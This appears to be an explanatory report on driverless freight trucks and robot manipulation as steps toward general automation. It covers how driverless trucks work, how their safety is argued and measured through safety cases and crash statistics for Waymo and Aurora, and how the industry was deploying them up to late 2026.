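# Driverless trucks and robot manipulation as routes to general automation, and how forecasts of them have fared

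## Why trucks and robot hands matter to the automation of work

General automation means machines that can do nearly all human work, physical and mental, at competitive cost. Nobody has built such machines. AI programs do a growing share of desk work, but a program running in a data centre cannot unload a pallet or change a dressing, so general automation also needs machines that can move around and handle objects.

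Engineers are trying to automate that physical part in two ways. One is to automate a single job, driving freight trucks on public roads, which requires very high reliability before anyone can remove the driver. The other is to train robots with arms and hands to handle many kinds of objects, a skill called manipulation, which starts from much lower reliability. Engineers, executives and forecasters have predicted dates for both for decades. Many of those dates have now passed, so predictions of general automation can be checked against that record.

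### How much work is physical

Most jobs are partly physical and partly mental, so no single number measures the physical share of employment. For the United States, the strength that jobs require is a reasonable official guide. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements Survey* classifies jobs by strength, and in 2025 30.3 percent of civilian workers had sedentary jobs, 33.7 percent light, 29.1 percent medium and 6.9 percent heavy or very heavy. The bureau's *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2024) defines sedentary work as lifting no more than 10 pounds and sitting for at least two-thirds of the day, while light work may involve lifting up to 25 pounds.

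These figures put the mainly physical share of employment between 36 percent (medium strength and above) and about 70 percent (everything that is not sedentary). The lower figure is surely too low, because it excludes light jobs, a level that includes 85 percent of waiters and 89 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers, whose work is mainly physical. The higher figure is probably too high, because it includes most retail salespeople, who spend much of their time talking to customers. Half of US employment is a reasonable working estimate, with a wide margin of error.

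Many knowledge-heavy jobs also have a physical side, which makes them harder to automate with software alone. Software developers sit for 97.1 percent of the workday, but pharmacists stand for 72.3 percent of it, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Requirements in the United States* (2026). Even if a program had all of a pharmacist's knowledge, someone would still have to work at the counter. Telework was available to only 14.7 percent of workers in 2025. That figure reflects what employers allow, so it undercounts the jobs that someone could do entirely through a screen, but it suggests that much work still happens in a particular place.

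In May 2025 the International Labour Organization estimated that one in four jobs worldwide is potentially exposed to generative AI, with clerical workers at highest risk of seeing their roles transformed, according to UN News' *AI threatens one in four jobs* (2025). A job can be exposed without being replaced. Better models will raise that share, mostly by exposing more desk jobs. The Carnegie Mellon roboticist Hans Moravec expected this gap between desk work and physical work. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he wrote that computers might soon automate most informational needs and still leave construction, repair, cleaning and transport in human hands. Some people now argue that very capable software would quickly close the gap by designing and running robots itself, but it would still need physical robots to do the work.

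### One job or thousands

Physical work is also spread across many occupations. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counted 155.5 million US jobs in about 830 occupations. The largest occupation, home health and personal care aides, had 4.3 million workers, or under 3 percent of the total. An engineer can try to automate one occupation completely or to build a machine that does some of the work in many of them.

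Trucking is the leading example of picking one job to automate. According to Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks*, an advocacy sheet from a developer of driverless trucks, the United States has about 3.3 million truck drivers, of whom roughly 400,000 drive long-haul. Long-haul routes are the natural place to start, and the World Economic Forum's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a white paper written with Boston Consulting Group, rated driving between freight hubs as the most promising use of automated trucks. Long-haul drivers hold about a quarter of one percent of the 155.5 million jobs in the Bureau's total, though the comparison is rough because that total leaves out the self-employed. Automating all long-haul trucking would therefore bring general automation closer by only about that share of jobs. Trucking matters more because it shows what it takes for a machine to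 do an ordinary physical job without a person present.

Self-driving trucks seemed about to take off for years without getting far, even though trucking looks like an easy job to automate first. As Paxton (2026) points out in *The State of Autonomous Trucks in 2026*, the job consists mostly of driving down a highway along a known route. Much of the difficulty is that a failure can kill. Road crashes of all kinds already kill about 1.2 million people a year worldwide, according to the World Economic Forum. A loaded truck in the United States can weigh 80,000 pounds, and at highway speed it can't safely get a manoeuvre wrong and try again, so a truck that drives correctly almost all the time is still too dangerous to run without a driver.

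Besides driving, truck drivers inspect their vehicles, couple trailers and secure loads. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, about two-thirds of workers in transport and material-moving occupations, a wider group that includes warehouse workers, must occasionally crouch, kneel or otherwise work low down, and about two-thirds must occasionally do fine work with their fingers. Driverless trucks leave these other tasks to people or to robots with hands.

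Robots would need to be good at manipulation, or handling objects, to do thousands of jobs, from stocking shelves to wiring a house. Industrial robots have handled objects for decades by repeating programmed movements on parts that always arrive in the same position. Outside such settings, a shirt is crumpled differently every time and cupboards are in a different place in every kitchen, so no programmer can write out the movements in advance. Researchers instead train a policy, a function that takes in camera images and joint positions and outputs movement commands many times a second. The policy is usually a neural network.

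Training a policy takes examples, many of which come from teleoperation, in which a person directly controls the robot from a distance while a computer records what the robot sensed and did. Increasingly, developers start with a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data and then adapted to many tasks. The best-known foundation models are the language models behind chatbots. Developers hope that a model that can already interpret a wide range of images and instructions will need fewer robot examples for each new task.

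Most failures in manipulation do little harm. A robot that drops a towel can pick it up again. If it succeeds on 95 percent of attempts and gets one retry, it succeeds 99.75 percent of the time, provided that the attempts are independent. Often they aren't, because the odd fold that caused the first failure will cause another. Long tasks are also less reliable. Without retries, a robot that succeeds at each step 95 percent of the time completes ten steps in a row only about 60 percent of the time. Because most failures do little harm, developers can put unreliable robots to work early and learn from the results, but an employer who has to send someone to rescue the robot every few minutes has not saved much labour.

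Some jobs require both versatility and reliability. Home health aides, who make up the largest occupation in the country, lift, wash, dress and feed people in homes that all differ, and a slip can injure a frail patient. Automating their work would take a single machine with something like the versatility that manipulation researchers want and the reliability that truck developers need.

### Shared obstacles

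Rare situations cause problems for both driverless trucks and robot hands. Moravec described this problem in the mobile robots that small companies sold to factories in the 1990s for transport, cleaning and security patrol. Customers routinely sent back robots that had run without a fault for a month and then got stuck in a corner or rolled over an employee's foot. They tolerated a mistake only after about six months of good work. Developers can reach that standard by fixing the most frequent failure, then the next most frequent, but each fix exposes a rarer problem that takes longer to find, since a fault that occurs once in a million miles takes, on average, a million miles of driving to appear.

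Real-world data is expensive for the same reason. The World Economic Forum describes real-world driving data as costly to collect and never exhaustive. Simulation can supply many unusual scenarios, but developers must still check the results on actual roads. Developers of language models had an easier start because people had already written an enormous amount of text for other purposes, whereas nobody had been recording the forces in their fingers during tasks such as tying shoelaces. Trucks have some advantage over robot hands in collecting data, because a test truck can gather it while hauling paid freight with a human driver aboard, while a teleoperated robot often takes up a person's time just to produce examples.

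Finally, the machines have to be built, whereas a software company can offer a new program to millions of customers within days. In July 2026 the manufacturer Roush, which fits trucks with Aurora's driving system, aimed to reach a production rate of 1,000 trucks a year by the end of 2026, according to FleetOwner's *Aurora launches second-generation driverless trucks to expand autonomous freight* (2026). A driverless truck can work longer hours than a person, so it may replace more than one driver, but production would still have to grow many times over to make much difference to 400,000 long-haul jobs.

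### Moravec's paradox

People tend to underestimate how hard driving and handling objects are to automate because both feel easy. In 1988 Moravec made the observation now known as Moravec's paradox, that it was fairly easy to get computers to match adults at checkers or on intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old.

In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) recalled that researchers at MIT and Stanford connected cameras and robot arms to their computers in the early 1970s. Their reasoning programs could by then keep up with first-year university students, but even the best programs for controlling the arms needed hours to find and lift a few toy blocks, and often failed. Twenty years later, Carnegie Mellon had computers that played chess at grandmaster level, but a robot to find and move the pieces on an ordinary board would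 still have been complicated and unreliable.

Driving is a similar example. By 1980 the Stanford Cart, an early computer-controlled vehicle, could use stereoscopic vision to map an obstacle course and steer through it, but Moravec noted that it took five hours to cover 30 metres.

Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals have depended on seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, and large parts of the brain have become very efficient at both. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than a hundred thousand years old, and people are not especially good at it, but this went unnoticed because they had no competition. To estimate the brain's hidden computation, he compared the retina with computer-vision programs that detect edges and motion, then scaled up to the whole brain. In 1991 this gave ten trillion operations a second. By 2000 his estimate was 100 trillion, and he called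 the extrapolation risky.

The evolutionary explanation is plausible but hard to test, and the computing-power figures no longer explain the paradox well. A single data-centre chip of the 2020s can exceed 100 trillion simple operations a second, yet robots still lack the manual dexterity of a competent adult. Computing power was clearly a bottleneck in 1980, but its growth since then has exposed other shortages, above all of training data. The paradox is best read as a warning that how hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it will be to automate.

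### Levels of automation and milestones

Engineers classify automation in road vehicles on a six-level scale from the standards body SAE International. At Level 0 a person does all the driving, perhaps with warnings or automatic emergency braking. A Level 1 system handles either steering or speed. A Level 2 system handles both, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. From Level 3 upwards the system does all the driving while it is engaged, according to SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). At Level 3 a person must still take over when the system signals, typically within about ten seconds.

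Level 4 removes that duty as long as the vehicle stays within its operational design domain, meaning the roads, weather, speeds and hours its makers designed it for. A Level 5 vehicle would drive anywhere, in all conditions. Driverless trucks, those with no one aboard who could take over the driving, are Level 4. The level describes who has to drive, not how safely the system drives or how large its domain is, so a slow shuttle in a car park and a truck crossing Texas at night can both be Level 4.

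Levels also don't measure a technology's commercial progress, so it helps to distinguish three milestones. In a demonstration, a machine does a task under conditions its developers chose, often with someone standing by. A driverless service does the work repeatedly for customers with nobody aboard who could take over, as Aurora began to do with freight in Texas in 2025. (A truck carrying an observer who rides along but isn't there to drive is a borderline case.) Deployment at scale means many machines working in many places at a cost that competes with human labour. For robot hands, similar stages would be a video of a robot folding a shirt, a robot working regular shifts in a customer's laundry with little help, and thousands of robots doing so for less than the cost of wages.

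The gaps between these milestones can be long. Moravec complained in 1991 that each fashionable approach to robot control produced simple showcase demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. In 2000 he estimated that commercial mobile robots used techniques that had first appeared in experiments about a decade earlier. Robotaxis illustrate the later gap. By 2025 they were running in selected American and Chinese cities, but the World Economic Forum found that the costs of software, infrastructure and expansion were slowing their spread. A forecast that driverless vehicles will "arrive" by a given year can therefore be right about a demonstration but wrong by many years about deployment at scale.

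## How a driverless truck works and how its safety is shown

Suppose a loaded truck is travelling on an interstate at night at 65 mph (29 metres a second), and a car has stalled across its lane. A human driver would notice the car, realise that it isn't moving, and brake or change lanes. A driverless truck has to take similar steps using sensors, software and motors, even if one of these parts fails partway through.

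### From sensors to brakes

Most driverless trucks carry three kinds of sensor that could detect the stalled car. Lidar sends out laser light and measures the reflections to find the distance to each point the light hits, day or night. Radar does the same with radio waves. It copes better with rain, fog and dust, but its picture is coarse, and a stationary car is hard to distinguish by radar alone because bridges and road signs also return echoes. Cameras record colour and fine detail, so they are best for recognising hazard lights and lane markings, but software has to estimate distance from their images, and darkness or glare can make those images unusable. Developers combine the three because they tend to fail in different conditions.

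Aurora's long-range lidar sends out a continuous beam whose frequency changes steadily. The system uses the frequency of the reflection to work out how far away a point is and how fast it is approaching. It can therefore tell from a single scan whether a car ahead is stationary.

Detection software, usually a set of neural networks, then groups the points and pixels into objects, labels them and tracks each one. Prediction software estimates where each object could go over the next several seconds. The stalled car will probably stay where it is, but its driver might climb out, and a van in the next lane might swerve. The planner compares possible manoeuvres, such as braking in lane or moving over, and rejects those that risk a collision. A controller turns the chosen path into steering and braking commands. The cycle repeats many times a second, so the truck can change its plan as it gets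 closer and sees more.

A mistake early in this chain can cause errors in every later step. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The National Transportation Safety Board's 2019 investigation found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software repeatedly reclassified her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and it discarded her earlier movements each time, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. The test driver, who should have caught the error, was not watching the road.

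### Stopping distances

To stop in time, the truck must detect the stalled car from at least its stopping distance away. This is the distance it covers before the brakes take hold plus the distance it covers while braking. For a speed v, a delay t and a steady deceleration a, the stopping distance is vt + v²/2a.

The table assumes a 1.5-second delay, typical of an alert human driver. A computer can react faster, but a truck's air brakes need perhaps half a second to build up pressure. US brake standards require most new tractors to stop from 60 mph within 250 feet when loaded, an average deceleration of about 4.7 m/s². The table's 4.5 m/s² is therefore reasonable for a dry road. The other decelerations are also round, typical values.

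| Vehicle and road, at 65 mph | Deceleration | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, dry | 7 m/s² | 44 m | 60 m | 104 m |
| Car, wet | 5 m/s² | 44 m | 84 m | 128 m |
| Loaded truck, dry | 4.5 m/s² | 44 m | 93 m | 137 m |
| Loaded truck, wet | 3 m/s² | 44 m | 140 m | 184 m |

Dipped headlights often don't reveal a dark object until it is less than 100 metres away, so a human truck driver at this speed might well hit an unlit car. Aurora's *First Quarter 2026 Shareholder Letter* (2026) gives its newest lidar a range of one kilometre, which it equates to more than 34 seconds of warning at highway speed. The arithmetic is right for a stationary object, since a truck travelling at 29 metres a second covers 1,000 metres in 34.5 seconds. A kilometre is more than five times the longest distance in the table. Even on ice, decelerating at only 1 m/s², the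 truck would need about 460 metres to stop.

The extra range is therefore mainly useful for avoiding emergency stops. A truck that brakes hard may jackknife, or the vehicle behind may run into it. Half a minute is enough to slow gently and find a gap in the next lane. But 34 seconds is the most warning the truck could have. Bends, hilltops and other vehicles block the view, and recognising an object takes much more than receiving a reflection from it. If a lidar's beams were 0.05 degrees apart, they would land almost 90 centimetres apart at one kilometre. About two would hit the back of a car across its width, and all of them might miss a strip of torn tyre.

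### Separate parts or one learned system

The chain from detection to control is a modular design, in which engineers build each part separately and specify what it passes to the next. If the truck brakes late for a car, they can check whether the fault was in detection or planning. But each part discards information that a later one might need. If detection passes on only a box labelled "car", the planner can't respond to one of the car's doors opening.

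The alternative is to train one large neural network to turn sensor data directly into driving. Training can then adjust every part of the network according to how well the whole system drives, and engineers don't have to decide in advance which details matter. But it is harder to find out why such a network made a mistake, or to guarantee that it will obey a particular rule.

Trucking companies combine the two approaches. Aurora keeps a modular structure but uses learned models throughout it. Its planner proposes many paths and ranks them with a model trained on good human driving, while engineers impose fixed rules, such as stopping at red lights. Waabi, a Toronto company that the computer scientist Raquel Urtasun founded in 2021, has gone further towards a single learned system. It trains its driving model as a whole, but designs it so engineers can still see what it has detected and where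 it predicts other vehicles will go.

The two sides disagree mostly about which problem is harder. Supporters of modular designs think it is showing that a system is safe, which is easier when they can test each piece. Supporters of learned systems think it is handling situations nobody planned for, and they expect a network trained on enough driving to generalise better than hand-written rules. Neither company has published crash statistics that would settle the question for trucks.

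### When something breaks

A human driver can compensate when some of a truck's equipment fails. If the power steering goes out, for example, the driver can still turn the wheel by force and pull over. A driverless truck needs a second way to steer and brake, along with backup power and computing, so that no single failure leaves it out of control. Lockridge (2026) reports in *Aurora Rolls Out Next Generation of Driverless Trucks for Commercial Freight* that Roush installs this duplicate equipment on the trucks Aurora launched in July 2026.

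Duplicate parts rarely fail at the same time if their failures are independent. If each of two steering motors failed once in 100,000 hours, both would fail in the same hour only about once in ten billion hours. But a software bug or a flooded connector could disable both at once, so engineers try to give the backup its own wiring and power supply, and sometimes a different design.

After a serious fault, the truck must stop in a reasonably safe place, which engineers call a minimal risk manoeuvre. The shoulder is usually best, but a bridge may not have one, and a truck that has lost a sensor may not be able to check the lane it needs to cross. Pulling over can also cause harm. In October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her and stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over.

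When a driverless truck can't make a decision by itself, a person elsewhere can provide remote assistance. They look at the truck's camera images and answer a question or suggest a route, for instance past a police officer who is waving traffic onto the shoulder. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says its remote staff provide additional information in challenging or uncommon situations while its software continues to drive. Remote assistance can't be relied on for emergency braking, because a truck at 65 mph travels another 14 metres during a half-second network delay, and mobile coverage can disappear.

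Few trucking companies publish how often they need this help. PlusAI, a developer that planned to launch in 2027, completed 76 percent of its trips without remote assistance in the first half of 2025 and was aiming for more than 90 percent (Knutsson, 2025, *Will autonomous trucks replace drivers by 2027?*). About one trip in four needed a person's advice, but answering a brief question during a five-hour trip takes far less labour than driving.

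### Why highways proved harder than expected

Highways have few pedestrians and no traffic lights, and everyone in a lane is going the same way, which makes driving easier, but speed cancels out much of that advantage. Under the table's assumptions, a car at 25 mph on a dry street can stop in about 26 metres. A loaded truck at 65 mph on a wet road needs seven times that distance, so it has to recognise hazards much further away, where its sensors give the least detail.

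Stopping is also less useful for a driverless truck than for a robotaxi when the software can't interpret a scene. A robotaxi can slow to a crawl, and the worst result is usually that it delays other drivers. A truck that stops in a highway lane becomes a hazard, so it has to keep driving competently while the software resolves the uncertainty.

Developers also take longer to collect examples of difficult situations on highways. A city car encounters cyclists and double-parked vans every day, so its developers quickly gather thousands of examples, but mattresses in the road and drivers going the wrong way are rare on any one stretch of highway. Roadworks are more common, and they change the lanes without warning. In May 2026, a year after its first driverless deliveries, Aurora was still preparing to extend driverless operation to heavier rain and the full range of complex roadworks on its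 routes.

Waymo, by contrast, began driverless service for the public on the streets of Phoenix in 2020 and kept its driverless cars off freeways through 2024. In mid-2026 it still had too few freeway miles for a statistical comparison with human drivers. City driving is difficult, but the lower speeds let Waymo operate without a driver while it was still improving its system.

### The safety case

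A company has to decide that its system is safe enough to drive without a human before the system has any record of doing so. The usual method is to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a particular use. It starts with a broad claim and breaks it into smaller claims until tests or analysis can support each one.

For the stalled car, one claim might be that the truck will not hit stationary vehicles on its approved routes. This claim depends on narrower ones: that the sensors can detect a dark car early enough in the heaviest rain the truck is allowed to drive in, that the planner will respond within a certain time, and that the truck can still stop if its main brake controller fails. Engineers would support these claims with track tests, records of supervised driving, simulations and failure rates for individual components.

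Aurora's published framework has five main claims. The first two are that the truck drives well when everything works and remains safe when parts fail. The other three are that the company keeps improving the truck, protects it against misuse and attack, and is trustworthy. The last claim matters because a well-designed truck can still be dangerous if managers ignore reports of near misses.

Waymo uses its safety case to argue that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. It divides up the possible hazards, sets a threshold for each and checks new software against those thresholds before release. Crash data collected afterwards shows whether the argument was sound. Deciding which risks are unreasonable takes judgement, and in the United States the company that wants to launch has largely made that judgement itself, sometimes with outside auditors.

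Companies also report how complete their safety cases are. Kodiak, another truck developer, put its case for driverless long-haul trucks at 93 percent in September 2026 and planned to launch by the end of the year, according to Heavy Duty Trucking's *Kodiak* (2026). PlusAI had reported 86 percent in the first half of 2025, about two years before its planned launch. Such a percentage measures progress through a list that the company drew up, so a hazard the company overlooked would not lower it. It is not the probability that the truck is safe, and two companies' figures aren't comparable.

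### How many miles would prove it

A more direct way to show that a truck is safe is to drive it for a long time and count the crashes. This is hard because serious crashes are rare even among human drivers. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US death rate at 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014.

If a system has fatal crashes independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance that it drives n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To find the highest rate reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5 percent, which makes rn equal to the natural logarithm of 20, or about 3. After n miles without a fatal crash, we can say with 95 percent confidence that the true rate is below about 3/n.

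Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). The US death rate was then 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was at least as safe as human drivers. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the fatality rate to within 20 percent, rather than only setting an upper limit on it, would require data on about 96 deaths, or 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

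Driverless trucks are far short of these totals. In April 2026 Aurora passed 370,000 driverless miles, many of them with an observer aboard, and reported no collisions attributed to its system, which excludes any it blamed on other drivers. By June the total was 440,000, according to Paxton. Even if there had been no crashes of any kind, those miles would show only that the crash rate was below about 7 per million miles (3 divided by 0.44 million).

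Driving 440,000 miles without a police-reported crash is weak evidence of safety. Waymo calculates from national data that 3.3 vehicles per million miles were involved in such crashes in 2022. A vehicle with that crash rate would have a 23 percent chance of covering 440,000 miles without one. Long-haul trucks should also crash less often than the average vehicle, because the average includes driving on city streets, where crashes are more frequent.

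A larger fleet would gather evidence faster, though evidence about deaths would still take longer than evidence about minor crashes. If 200 trucks each drove 250,000 miles a year, they would cover 50 million miles a year between them. About a week without a crash would be enough to show that their overall crash rate was below 3.3 per million miles, but reaching 275 million miles without a death would take five and a half years. At 225,000 miles a year, which Aurora reports as the current pace of some of its trucks, it would take just over six years. By then the company would have replaced the software many times, and the early miles would be evidence about a system it no longer used.

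A fleet can gather good evidence about common, minor crashes fairly soon, but it has to start operating long before anyone can measure its death rate. Developers therefore have to rely on their safety cases at the start. Robotaxis, which have driven hundreds of times as far as driverless trucks, give the best indication of how a safety case can hold up once the vehicles are operating.

### Waymo's crash record

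The latest peer-reviewed comparison is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, who worked with Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles that Waymo's cars drove with no one at the wheel. It compares Waymo's crashes, taken from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, with police-reported crashes of human-driven cars on similar roads in the same cities.

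The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. Waymo's rate of such crashes with a reported injury was 96 percent lower than the human rate (95 percent confidence interval: 87 to 99 percent), and its rate of those in which an airbag inflated was 91 percent lower (76 to 98 percent). Its rates of injury crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were also significantly lower, and its rate was not significantly higher for any of the 11 crash types.

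Waymo publishes more recent figures using the same methods. Through June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver and had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82 percent below the human benchmark of 3.77. The rate of crashes that caused a serious injury or death was 95 percent lower. The mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but Waymo does not report deaths separately because it considers the mileage still too small for a statistically significant result.

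Since Waymo supplied both the cars and many of the researchers, an independent check is valuable. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is one such check, done for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US insurers fund. The main difficulty was that robotaxi companies had to report even trivial scrapes, while about half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). Teoh and colleagues therefore read the descriptions of 736 crashes involving automated vehicles and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, answering yes or maybe for only 22 percent.

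This left 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's crash rate was 68 percent lower (confidence interval 60 to 75 percent), and its injury crash rate was 81 percent lower. The method is subjective, but it shares few assumptions with Waymo's own method, so their agreement makes it hard to attribute the whole difference to flaws in the data.

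A third approach uses insurance claims instead of police reports. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than the overall driving population, according to a summary in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Compared with recent cars with driver-assistance features, the reductions were 86 and 90 percent, so the newness of Waymo's vehicles explains little of the difference.

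### Objections to the comparisons

The size of the reduction depends heavily on which human drivers are used for comparison, most clearly in San Francisco. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues used 1.27. Waymo's figure includes an estimate of unreported injuries and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. The IIHS figure covers the wider urban area, including Oakland, and makes no such adjustments. Waymo's injury rate was 90 percent lower than its own benchmark and about 76 percent lower than the IIHS one. For police-reportable crashes of all kinds, though, IIHS found a reduction of only 35 percent in San Francisco.

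Removing Waymo's correction for unreported injuries does not change the overall result much. The correction assumes that 32 percent of human injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without it, the benchmark for all cities falls from 3.77 to about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction relative to that benchmark falls from 82 to 74 percent.

Empty cars are a more serious complication, because a crash then has fewer people to hurt. Teoh and colleagues found that 48 percent of the crashed driverless Waymos had nobody inside. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) uses federal reports from every automated-vehicle operator to compare the severity of their crashes with that of human drivers' crashes. Someone was hurt in 28 percent of the more serious driverless crashes, against 66 percent of comparable human ones. Among driverless vehicles with someone inside, the share was 44 percent, so empty vehicles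 accounted for about 42 percent of the gap. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and that crashes with airbag deployments also fell by 82 percent. This is a good answer to the claim that empty seats explain the whole reduction in injuries, though they probably explain some of it.

The IIHS data gives little support to other critics' argument that robotaxis may brake so abruptly that human drivers run into them. Other vehicles struck Waymos from behind 40 percent less often per mile than they struck human-driven cars, although the confidence interval just includes no difference. Jang found that automated vehicles were rear-ended about eight times for each time they rear-ended another vehicle, compared with a ratio of one to one among human drivers.

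The operators write the crash descriptions, which is some reason to be wary of them. When Jang had a language model read them, it identified the automated vehicle as the striking one in only 7 of the 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact indicated that it was. Jang based the one-in-eight figure on the contact data, but the IIHS researchers used the descriptions to judge which vehicle had struck the other. Their finding that Waymos rear-end other vehicles 91 percent less often is also based on only two crashes.

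Average human driving may also be too low a standard, as the title of Streetsblog USA's *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues accept that a crash rate below this average does not by itself make a vehicle safe. But robotaxis currently replace average drivers, so comparing the two is the right way to estimate how many crashes robotaxis prevent. A comparison with sober, attentive drivers would be a better test of the technology, but nobody records how many miles such people drive.

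Evidence about deaths is still limited. Human drivers in the IIHS comparison were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, or about 1.1 over the distance Waymo drove. Waymo had none, but a fleet with the human rate would have had a one-in-three chance of having none.

### Why the results do not carry over to trucks

The studies are strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate, but they provide little evidence about trucks. The IIHS comparison included no freeway miles, and nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less. A fully loaded truck at 65 mph has more than a hundred times the kinetic energy of a two-tonne car at 25 mph, so a rare mistake would do far more damage.

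Interstates also have different kinds of crashes from city streets. Of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates its cars avoided through June 2026, 389 were collisions at intersections, which interstates don't have. The reduction was much smaller, at 48 percent, for rear-end crashes, which do happen on highways. In most of those, another driver probably hit the Waymo, and an automated truck could not prevent all such crashes either.

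Truck companies also use different sensors, software and safety procedures, and even among robotaxis, one company's record is weak evidence about another's. Teoh and colleagues could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company published enough mileage data, and they warn against applying their results elsewhere. Researchers could still use the same method to compare driverless trucks' crash rates with those of professional drivers on the same highways, if truck operators published their miles by road type.

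### What simulation can and cannot add

Developers can't wait for a thousand cars to stall in front of their trucks, so they simulate a stalled car in software and vary the rain, the light and the traffic. As a rough calculation, suppose that one kind of obstruction appears once in 100,000 miles of highway driving, and that the system handles it in 3,000 varied simulations without a crash. By the 3/n rule, the chance of a crash is then below one in 1,000 each time the obstruction appears, or fewer than one such crash per 100 million miles. Establishing the same result on the road would have taken 300 million miles of driving.

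Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the human drivers with the company's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the chain of events, and 82 percent when it replaced the other driver.

The calculation is reliable, however, only if the estimate of how often the obstruction appears is accurate and the simulated rain, brakes and human drivers behave like real ones. The simulator can't establish either. If either is wrong, running more simulations makes the answer more precise but doesn't correct it. The calculation also treats situations that nobody has included as if they never happen, unless the simulated traffic produces them unprompted.

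*TeraSim* (2025) simulates continuous, realistic traffic in which dangerous situations can arise without a script. In about 6,000 test runs, the open-source driving system Autoware crashed roughly once every 240 miles, more than 2,000 times as often as an average human driver. The test gave Autoware perfect information about the vehicles and traffic lights around it, so the crashes exposed weaknesses in its planning. For the same reason, the test could not reveal sensor failures that a truck company has to worry about, such as not detecting a stalled car on a dark, wet highway until it is too late to stop.

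## Where driverless trucks operate and what they cost

By December 2026, at most a few hundred driverless trucks were hauling paid freight, on a few highways in the southern United States and on oilfield roads in West Texas. Other trucks were driving themselves on the same highways with a person in the cab, either a safety driver ready to take over or an observer who wasn't expected to drive. Companies call all of these trucks "autonomous", so it is often hard to tell from an announcement whether anyone was aboard.

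### Aurora on the highway

Aurora began driverless freight runs between Dallas and Houston at the end of April 2025. Within three weeks it put a person back in the cab at the request of Paccar, which makes the Peterbilt trucks Aurora was using. Paccar wanted an observer because some of the parts were prototypes, according to Trucking Dive. Aurora kept counting the miles as driverless. Its executives argued, correctly, that the observer "does not operate" the truck, and said the observer has no responsibility to do so, MarketBeat reported.

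Aurora kept expanding with the observer aboard. It added night driving in summer 2025 and opened a 600-mile route from Fort Worth to El Paso that October, according to its *Third Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025). Five trucks were then making regular deliveries without a driver, and the company expected to have ten by the end of the year, according to Transport Topics' *Aurora Prepares for Pivotal Launches as Losses Continue in Q3*.

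Aurora's trucks passed 100,000 total driverless miles in early October 2025 and 250,000 in January 2026 (*AUR Q4 2025 Earnings Call*), and had reached about 440,000 by June. They averaged roughly 45,000 miles a month in the autumn and a little under 40,000 in the first half of 2026. An average American tractor-trailer covers somewhat over 60,000 miles a year, so Aurora's driverless service was covering about as many miles as eight ordinary trucks. Aurora described early 2026 as "a period of disciplined transition" while it prepared a new fleet.

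Aurora put its new trucks, International's LT model, into service without observers in July 2026. It had planned to launch them in the second quarter, so they were a few weeks late. Their hardware kit is designed to last a million miles and should cost half as much as the previous one, according to Aurora (2026).

Aurora aimed to have more than 200 trucks running without an observer by the end of 2026. In late July it said that customers had already taken up all 200, and that Roush, which installs the equipment, would reach a rate of 1,000 trucks a year in October. At that rate, Roush would equip about 83 trucks a month, or 250 in the last quarter. Aurora could therefore meet its target if production grew on schedule, but would miss it if production slipped by a month or two.

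The 200 trucks are best treated as a plan until Aurora reports how many are in service. In mid-November, Kessler Topaz Meltzer & Check, a law firm that represents shareholders, was asking Aurora's investors to contact it about an investigation (*AUR Investigation Reminder*, 2026). Law firms often publish such notices after a company's shares fall, so this one is a reason for some caution, but it doesn't show how many trucks were on the road.

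The trucks seem to handle ordinary traffic well. *The Most Polite Trucker in America Is a Driverless 18-Wheeler* (Fung, 2026) describes one letting several cars merge from an on-ramp on a crowded stretch of Interstate 45, and another changing lanes to give room to a truck on the shoulder. The trucks can't honk on their own, and Aurora says they don't need to.

### Kodiak and the other American developers

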